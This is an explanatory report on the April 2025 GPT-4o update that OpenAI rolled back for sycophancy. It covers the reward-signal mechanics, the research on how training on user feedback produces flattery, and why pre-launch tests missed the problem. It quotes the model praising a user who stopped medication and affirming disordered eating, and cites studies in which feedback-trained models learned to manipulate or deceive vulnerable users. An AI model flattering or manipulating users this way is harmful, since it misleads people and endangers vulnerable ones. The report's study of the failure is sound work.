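# The April 2025 GPT-4o Sycophancy Rollback and OpenAI's Account of Its Launch Decision

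## What did OpenAI release in April 2025, and how was it withdrawn?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and endorsed bad or dangerous ideas. OpenAI then published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. In the second, it wrote that it had released the update because the users who tried it liked it, even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

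Researchers call the fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. María Victoria Carro, who directs research at an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN (2025) that all current models show it to some degree. The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic enough for ordinary users to notice over a weekend.

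### One name, several models

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. By the company's count, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. Someone who used GPT-4o in January 2025 and again in April was therefore using two different models under the same name.

OpenAI's announcements also gave little detail about how its updates changed the model. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, the company wrote that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not yet explain in detail how the responses differed because measuring such changes was still a research problem. In January 2025 it listed heavier use of emoji among the improvements. The update of 27 March 2025 was supposed to make GPT-4o feel "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, the software developer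 Simon Willison wrote that a single tweet was a frustrating way to announce what looked like a significant upgrade. Users soon complained about that version too. On 22 April, two days before the next rollout began, *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported that they found it too eager to please.

Such an update mostly changes the model's post-training. A language model first learns from large amounts of text, and post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. OpenAI's second post described two steps. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This score is called the reward signal. OpenAI uses several at once, including signals for whether an answer is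 correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight given to each strongly affects the model's final personality. Teams test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them into one candidate model. The April candidate included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which OpenAI believes helped make the model more prone to flattery.

Among other things, OpenAI rewards its models for following its Model Spec, a public document on how they should behave. The February 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) relies largely on examples, each pairing a user's message with sample replies that the company marks as compliant or as violations. In the Model Spec's passage on sycophancy, as quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should be "a firm sounding board" for a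 user's ideas "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI had therefore ruled out sycophancy in writing before it released a sycophantic model.

A candidate model goes through several checks between training and release. In offline evaluations, OpenAI runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, without live users, and scores its answers in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. In expert testing, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model and judge how it feels to use. Safety evaluations mostly cover what a malicious user could do with the model and how it answers on serious subjects such as suicide, and a bad result can stop a release. The last check is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI then compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down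 ratings, preferences between paired answers and use of the product. None of the checks before the April launch measured sycophancy.

### What the update told people

A user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

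ChatGPT also encouraged users who described dangerous behaviour. A user feigning an eating disorder wrote about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate the feeling. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", which Bloomberg reported and the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeated. In another message, an X account that often criticises AI companies said it had stopped taking medication and left its family, who it said were sending radio signals through the walls. The model's answer, which VentureBeat (2025) printed in full, began by thanking the user for their trust and continued, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

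These are screenshots that users chose to post, and several of those users were baiting the model. A screenshot can show that the model was capable of a reply, but not how often it gave such replies or what the user had typed earlier in the conversation. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a BBC report by Gerken, notes that OpenAI declined to comment on a similar case, in which a Reddit user said that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop medication. OpenAI did, however, concede the general pattern. In its first post, the company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". In its second, it wrote that the model had also been validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, and that this raised safety concerns.

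OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure includes people who had picked another model or did not open ChatGPT while the April update was live. OpenAI did not estimate in either post how many people had talked to the updated model.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April, so the company and the press often call it the "April 25th" update. That Friday, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality". Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, called the new version "super engaging". The release notes listed better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responded. OpenAI published no benchmark scores, as Neowin's *OpenAI releases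 improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted the same day. It also did not offer the new version to developers through its API, so outsiders had to chat with the model to find out what had changed.

Users complained over the weekend, mostly on X and Reddit. One X user wrote that their sister, who was "non technical", had noticed the constant validation and was finding it hard to trust ChatGPT any more. Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for about three days during the boardroom crisis of November 2023, said that tuning models to be people-pleasers was dangerous. OpenAI staff monitored usage and feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April, the company later wrote, it was clear that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Altman wrote publicly that night that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y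 and annoying", and that fixes were on the way. He was referring to more than the version released three days earlier.

The first fix, released late that same night, changed the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that OpenAI puts before every conversation and that users do not normally see. Rewriting it is quick because it requires no new training. OpenAI did not publish either version, but a well-known jailbreaker (someone who specialises in getting chatbots past their restrictions) had extracted both, and Willison (2025) set them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

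OpenAI confirmed that the old system prompt's phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the trouble, and other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt since long before the update. Willison added both points as a correction, having at first believed that the old wording was to blame. McLaughlin had encouraged that idea on Monday, when he wrote that OpenAI had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. The newsletter Interconnects also pointed out that OpenAI had changed the model itself as well as its instructions. The new prompt could soften the behaviour for a day or two, but OpenAI had to withdraw the model to get rid of it.

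OpenAI began rolling back the update on Monday 28 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the teams responsible for ChatGPT met that day in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters to work out what had gone wrong. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults while it switched models. On Tuesday 29 April, Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back" for free users and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. Based on these dates, nobody can have had the April update for much more than five days. OpenAI returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, though reports differ on which one.

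After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it answered that there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity. The weekend before the rollback, it had replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", according to Nolan. The prompts differed, so this is only a loose comparison, not a test. GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026.

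### The two explanations

In its first post, OpenAI set out to explain what had happened, why it mattered and what the company would do about it. It discussed the causes only briefly, saying it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The post did not mention the tests before launch or how the company had decided to release the model. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin", but thought it more notable that OpenAI had published an article about the fault on its news site at all. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on the company's own forum, a user complained that the explanation "sidesteps the core concern" and that nobody was being held accountable.

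Three days later OpenAI published a second post, which addressed why it had not caught the problem before launch. The post outlines how the company trains and checks its models, gives an early theory of what went wrong in training, and lists changes to the process. OpenAI also describes how it weighed favourable test results against testers' unease, and admits that launching "was the wrong call". Willison (2025) was "delighted" with the post and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write to explain why a service failed and what they will change. The second post seems to deserve its better reception, because readers can follow how the mistake got through and argue with the company's reasoning, rather than just learn from the first post that OpenAI made a mistake. But in July 2025 four former US government technologists, writing in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025),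 were still asking who had authorised the release and what level of performance the model had needed to reach.

When the update reached users, they had only Altman's one-line announcement and a release note about subtle changes. OpenAI later explained that it had said so little because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. It disclosed the testers' doubts, and its reasons for overriding them, on 2 May, a week after the rollout was complete and only after many users had seen the model fail. OpenAI might never have disclosed them if users had not complained.

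A company that explains a failure afterward knows which warning turned out to matter and can look for the cause. But it also knows the outcome, and it can choose which of the earlier arguments to mention and how much weight to say they carried. A dated document from before the launch would have recorded the decision, the evidence, the doubts and the names of the people who decided while the outcome was still unknown. OpenAI has published only the later kind of account for the April update. Can an explanation written after a failure substitute for reasons recorded before the release?

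## How did the training changes produce flattery?

In its second post, OpenAI said the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the part of the training that had been holding sycophancy in check.

### From imitation to scores

During supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training, the model learns to imitate sample replies. It can pick up flattery from them, but nothing in this stage pushes it to flatter more than they do.

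In reinforcement learning, the model has no sample reply to copy, so it can learn behaviour that nobody demonstrated or asked for if it scores well. People cannot rate every reply a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings people would give.

The simplest way to combine several reward signals is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

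Each r is the reply's score on one signal, each w is that signal's weight, and R is the total that training is designed to raise. OpenAI has not published its own formula, which may be more complicated.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, along with others that OpenAI did not name. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the sum of reward signals used in training. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the votes this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI did not say that it had lowered the weight on its "primary reward signal", but adding a new signal would reduce the primary signal's share of the total even if its weight stayed the same.

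### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can either point out the weaknesses or praise the plan. The two replies get these scores, which are invented:

| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs signal has a weight of w, the primary signal has a weight of 1 − w. The candid reply then scores 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w, and the flattering reply scores 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w. The candid reply's score minus the flattering reply's is 0.3 − 0.8w, so the flattering reply scores higher when w exceeds 0.375. At a weight of 0.3, the candid reply scores 0.68 and the flattering reply scores 0.62. At 0.45, the two scores are reversed.

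Now suppose OpenAI had given the thumbs signal a weight of only 0.15. That reduces the candid reply's lead by 0.12, from 0.3 to 0.18. Suppose also that the memory change and the fresher data each reduce the lead by 0.12. Any one of the three changes leaves the candid reply 0.18 ahead, and any two leave it 0.06 ahead. All three together put it 0.06 behind.

Can a gap as small as 0.06 matter? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard mathematical model of this kind of training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In that model, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βR) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β stands for how hard training pushes toward high scores. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 10, which is again an invented figure, the shares come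 out like this:

| Changes included | Candid reply's lead | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
| Any one | 0.18 | 14% |
| Any two | 0.06 | 35% |
| All three | −0.06 | 65% |

A team that tried any one of these changes alone would get a model that still answered candidly about six times in seven. Flattery would have almost tripled, but the team would know this only if it was counting flattering replies. Harder training makes the jump from two changes to three much more abrupt. With β at 50, 5% of replies are flattering with two changes and 95% with three.

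The example assumes that the effects of the changes add together. Real changes can strengthen or cancel each other, so separate tests are even less reliable for predicting the combined model's behavior than the table suggests.

### Why approval rewards agreement

The example also assumes that users rate flattering replies higher. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Researchers had been measuring this tendency for well over a year before the update.

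The best-known study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one, and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being chosen, other things being equal. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. The crowdworkers' choices also rewarded truthfulness.

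Small preferences like these can have larger effects once a reward model has learned them. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. These rates are probably closer to a worst case than to everyday use, because the researchers selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts.

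Optimising for the reward model also did not always increase sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds decreased when the researchers instead used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for these mixed results. For each of many prompts containing a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting more strongly for high scores made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, which were the majority. Stronger optimisation therefore makes whichever kind of reply already scores higher more common.

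Whether training on ratings produces flattery may depend on who does the rating. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company the year before, wrote that sycophancy "probably results" when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies. He considered the effect of this overlap important and understudied, according to his remark quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025). ChatGPT's thumbs buttons work this way, because the user who holds the belief or wrote the business plan also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, which they did not test: a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer replies that confirm it, and the user is the rater most likely to share it.

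The best available comparison partly supports the idea. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, examined three datasets of human choices between replies. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset that Sharma's team had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

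Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. The datasets differed more when users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong. Chatbot Arena voters then favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. One would expect this gap from Schulman's remark, but the datasets also differ in their instructions, raters and user claims, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from people grading answers to their own prompts.

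### What happens when a company trains on user reactions

Meta has published an experiment much closer to what OpenAI did and, unlike OpenAI, disclosed the weight it gave each reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply, which they did for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each signal had its own set of prompts, so these weights do not work quite like those in the formula above.

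In a live trial, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Replies became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight also began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, in one case turn after turn. It did this because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

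In Han and colleagues' experiment, a reward based on users' reactions changed a model's personality at a fairly low weight, and the model lost some helpfulness even at the setting they considered a healthy balance. Their reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on it would do little to reinforce correcting a user who is wrong. They did not measure sycophancy, so the experiment cannot show that hearts or thumbs produce it.

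Before the April update, researchers had warned that training on user feedback could produce worse effects than flattery. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The simulations show that a model can harm a small group while behaving well toward most users. Because they were built to study this danger, they can't be used to estimate how often it would happen in a real product.

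### Is preference training the main culprit?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenges the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from training on people's preferences. It reports three sycophancy tests on published versions of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, from every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

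This is good evidence about where a model's ordinary level of sycophancy comes from. The question about the April update is why one version of GPT-4o flattered so much more than the version before it. A new reward signal could cause such a jump even if most of the older model's sycophancy came from earlier training. The three open models also learned from pairs of chosen and rejected replies rather than from single votes by the people who had asked the questions. Yang and colleagues point out that some of the fine-tuning data was written by larger models that had already been through preference training.

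Still, their result is a reason not to attribute the flattery to the thumbs signal alone. OpenAI redoes its post-training for each update, and the newer data could have introduced flattery through its sample replies. Even training for a friendlier tone can have this effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that fine-tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief.

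### What memory may have added

ChatGPT's memory lets the model use facts about a user and content from that user's earlier conversations. OpenAI wrote that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. In its second post, OpenAI did not explain whether the memory change in the April update affected the training itself or only the information the model received during conversations.

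Memory can encourage flattery even without new training, because a model that knows what a user believes and hopes for has more to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

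Adding a memory profile of the student raised the rate of such replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. The students' full conversations affected the first three models much less than the profiles did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information in the profile.

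Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect across 14 models. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when they placed a profile of a fictional user directly before that user's question, while a profile of someone else made little difference. Every model showed an increase with the user's own profile, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April update.

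OpenAI's cautious statement fits these findings, which show that memory can amplify sycophancy but that its effect varies greatly between models. Memory was probably not the main cause in April, since OpenAI ended the episode by replacing the model, and neither of its posts mentions switching memory off.

### Should companies train on user approval?

Emmett Shear thought OpenAI should stop training models on reward signals from users. He argued that any reward signal encourages a model to find shortcuts, and that what matters is the signal's source. He considered it tolerable for a model to cheat on mathematics problems by producing answers that are technically correct but do not hold up. But if the signal comes from users, he wrote, the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS".

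Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the company's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, was glad that OpenAI had published the second post. But he thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong".

Lambert, who works on post-training and writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributed the flattery to a training and evaluation error. He guessed that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. A score is over-optimised when training keeps raising it after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. He wrote that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimise the simplest one. He also thought OpenAI had taken a risk by training directly on user data "without sufficient controls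 in place". He rejected the suspicion, common among people he respected, that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. He thought developers would never fully solve the problems of learning from human feedback and would have to manage them.

OpenAI blamed the signal from user votes but still called it "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In its second post, the company did not promise to stop training on the votes.

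OpenAI's example covers only half of the signal. Lambert found it easy to see why a frustrated user would click thumbs-down, but had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. A company could use only the thumbs-down clicks. That would remove the most direct reward for flattery, but users can also click thumbs-down because they dislike being corrected, so those clicks would still need checking.

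Giving up user votes altogether would not fully solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, with no human votes. The judge used written criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that the researchers had deliberately chosen as likely to cause trouble. The criteria for supportiveness, written by another AI model, rewarded replies that "validate their views". Models trained to favour these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. The effect was small but appeared for all 20 values.

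Shapira and colleagues propose keeping human feedback but subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the worked example with all three changes, that penalty is 0.06, just enough to cancel the flattering reply's lead. They have not fully tested the method, and it depends on software that can reliably recognise unwarranted agreement.

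The evidence supports Lambert's position more than a complete ban, because Meta's results depended heavily on the weight. But it also supports Lowe's caution, because a company can manage this risk only if it measures how often its model wrongly agrees with users, and OpenAI was not doing that when it added the signal.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not publish the weight of the thumbs signal or any other signal. It did not explain what the primary reward signal measures, how it turned votes into scores, or whether it used a reward model to do so. It also did not report retraining the April update with the thumbs signal, the memory change, and the fresher data removed one at a time to compare how much each version flattered. The company had tested changes separately before combining them, but in the worked example separate tests would not reveal a problem, because the candid reply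 still scores higher than the flattering one after each individual change.

Removing the changes one at a time would be more revealing, although it might not identify a single cause. In the worked example, removing any one of the three changes makes the candid reply rank first again, so each looks like the cause. If the thumbs signal in the actual update did far more damage than the other changes, this test would show it.

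OpenAI has given a plausible mechanism for the April update's flattery and named the likely contributors, but outsiders cannot work out how much the thumbs signal contributed, or whether giving it a lower weight would have prevented the problem. OpenAI has since been more specific about a less serious fault that is much easier to measure. *Where the goblins came from*, published in 2026, traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal that favoured such words. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. It also showed that mentions dropped in one model after it retired a personality setting called "Nerdy".

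## Why did the tests before launch look good?

OpenAI checked the April update in several ways before releasing it. Lambert considered these checks standard industry practice and estimated that they gave the company hundreds of separate signals. Most were favourable, and many of those may have been accurate, because they measured qualities other than the one that had gone wrong.

### The review, check by check

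Some of OpenAI's checks are launch-blocking, so a bad result stops a release until the company has dealt with it. OpenAI uses others only to track progress or inform a judgement. The table follows OpenAI's second post.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update | Could a bad result stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | Not stated |
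| Expert testing | How the model feels in use, judged against the Model Spec | Some testers felt it was slightly off | Not formally |
| Safety evaluations | Misuse by malicious users; answers on suicide and health | Not published | Yes |
| Hallucination and deception evaluations | False statements and misleading behaviour | Not published | Generally no; OpenAI used them to track progress |
| Frontier-risk checks | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | OpenAI did not say whether it ran them | Yes, where they apply |
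| Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | OpenAI did not say whether it did any | Yes, where it applies |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, preferences between two answers, usage | Users seemed to like the model | Not stated |

OpenAI treats its offline scores as a stand-in for how useful a model will be. A model can become much more sycophantic without scoring any lower on many such tests. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions. When they told the model to put accuracy first, it answered 53.0% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. When they told it to agree with the user even at the expense of facts, it scored 53.6%. In another test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers. By the end of those conversations, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time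 and the agreeable version 8.7%. Like MMLU-Pro, most math and coding tests don't include a user's opinion for the model to agree with.

OpenAI's offline tests also covered chat and personality, and the company wrote that the tests of behaviour in particular had looked good. It has not published the tests, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of replies scored well. If the graders were looking for warmth and helpfulness, they may have given flattering replies higher scores.

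The April update presumably passed the safety evaluations, since they could have stopped the launch. But those evaluations focused on malicious users, while the people at risk in April were ordinary users whose bad ideas the model encouraged. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but someone who announces that they have stopped taking their medication is not asking a question. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (Jessica, 2025), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, called it naive to assume that a model's personality can be separated from other safety risks, since people already knew that chatbots could persuade users of false things.

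OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it mostly used them to track its overall progress. It would probably have used a sycophancy evaluation the same way, so even if one had existed in April, OpenAI could have seen a bad score and still been free to launch.

OpenAI runs frontier-risk checks only on models that might be among the most capable. It uses red teaming for those models and for risky new kinds of product. An update the company expected to be "fairly subtle" may not have qualified for either. Red teamers could well have found the problem, since several of the screenshots that embarrassed OpenAI came from users who were simply baiting the model.

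### What the A/B test counted

Flattery can raise thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half were given a model that endorsed what they had done, and the rest one that disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing model rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

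An A/B test between those two models would have favoured the one that left people less willing to reconcile. But the experiment compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version. The April update presumably differed much less from the version before it.

Naveed and Fain's results make it harder to attribute the A/B test results to flattery alone. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the version told to put accuracy first and 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. But people did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the version with no instructions, and they did not exchange more messages with them. The ordinary model was already quite agreeable, and more agreement seems to have added little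 to satisfaction. With only about fifty people per version, though, the study could have missed a small preference that a large A/B test would detect.

Test users may have liked the April update partly because some of the changes besides the thumbs signal were real improvements. Lambert suggested that the new model may have been a far better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test correctly measured what users liked, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat the result as evidence that the model was fit to release.

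Other companies rely on similar measures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot developer that runs an A/B test for every model update and judges success mainly by how many users engage with the chatbot and how much they engage. A company can add a measure of sycophancy to such a test by grading how sycophantic a random sample of replies from both groups is, as OpenAI later did for GPT-5.

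### Averages and rare harm

Even a good measure can mislead when a company looks only at the average. Suppose OpenAI shows 10,000 test users a pair of answers, one from each version, and 54% prefer the new one. (These numbers and the ones that follow are invented, because OpenAI has disclosed only that it tested a "small number" of users.) If people had no real preference, the share choosing the new version would still vary by chance around 50%, with a standard error of

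√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005,

or half a percentage point. A lead of four points is therefore eight standard errors from an even split, and chance is not a plausible explanation. The team can be confident that users prefer the new version.

But the 54% may combine two different groups. Suppose 95% of the comparisons are about homework, code and other everyday tasks, and users prefer the new version in 55% of them. The other 5% are about personal troubles, and users prefer it in only 35% of those. The overall figure is 0.95 × 55% + 0.05 × 35% = 54%. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on testing interactive language models, recommends measuring performance separately for each important kind of prompt. That would work here, because with 500 personal comparisons the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a result of 35% would be easy to detect.

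Splitting the results by topic would work only because the users in this example disliked the new answers. If people with personal troubles enjoy being told they are right, as Cheng's participants did, the new version will win in that group too. Splitting the results stops the average from hiding how one group responded, but users' approval is still a poor measure of whether the advice was good.

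Serious harm may also be too rare for a small test to reveal. Suppose the new version seriously harms one user in 5,000, for instance by encouraging someone to stop taking a medicine. A test with 10,000 users would include two such cases on average, and there is about a 14% chance that it would include none. Two thumbs-down clicks would not noticeably change the average rating, and a user persuaded by dangerous advice might click thumbs-up. Among 500 million users, the same rate of harm would produce about 100,000 cases.

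A much bigger test would help. If the old version already harmed one user in 10,000, OpenAI would need about 270,000 users on each version to detect the doubling at three standard errors. A company with hundreds of millions of users can manage that. Recognising the harm is harder, because it may happen after the conversation has ended. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that emotional dependency and mental distress were particularly hard to measure, partly because they appeared to be uncommon.

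### First impressions

OpenAI has not disclosed how long the A/B test lasted. It had released its previous update to GPT-4o only four weeks earlier, so a comparison with that version cannot have run for longer. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) reports that companies usually cannot run experiments long enough to observe long-term effects, partly because keeping a group of users on an old model costs money and splits the product. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that predicting these effects from short experiments is also difficult.

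People may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later. The journalist Sharon Goldman used the April update for feedback on outlines, and it called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her instincts. Goldman (2025) recalled in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A thumbs-up in the first few days would have recorded her pleasure but not her later doubts.

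*When Both Sides Adapt* also points out that people's prompts depend on the replies they have had before, so a new model gradually changes the conversations used to test it. Someone who gets warm approval after sharing a minor personal matter may come back with a more serious one. A short test could end before many users do so.

The public noticed the sycophancy within a weekend, though the test users had not. One likely reason is that test users see only their own conversations and usually don't know that other people are getting a different model. After the rollout, people could post screenshots and find that strangers had received the same praise. A 54% preference for the new version also leaves 46% who preferred the old one, and across all of ChatGPT's users that would be a very large number of people with a reason to complain.

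### How to test for sycophancy

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec had a rule about it and the company says it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its researchers were studying related problems, including mirroring (copying the user's manner) and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work was not yet part of pre-release testing. OpenAI added a new evaluation set for emotional reliance only with an update in October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

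Developers already had a way to test for sycophancy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a large collection of test questions written by language models, including a set on sycophancy. In each question, an imaginary user describes themselves and their beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two answers. A model that ignores the user's beliefs should match them about half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recount that larger models more often repeated the answer the user preferred. This gave developers an early warning that the problem might not disappear as models improved.

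Researchers still use these questions. In Naveed and Fain's study, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions agreed with the user 71.7% of the time on questions about language-processing research. The version told to put accuracy first agreed 54.8% of the time, and the most sycophantic version agreed 89.5% of the time.

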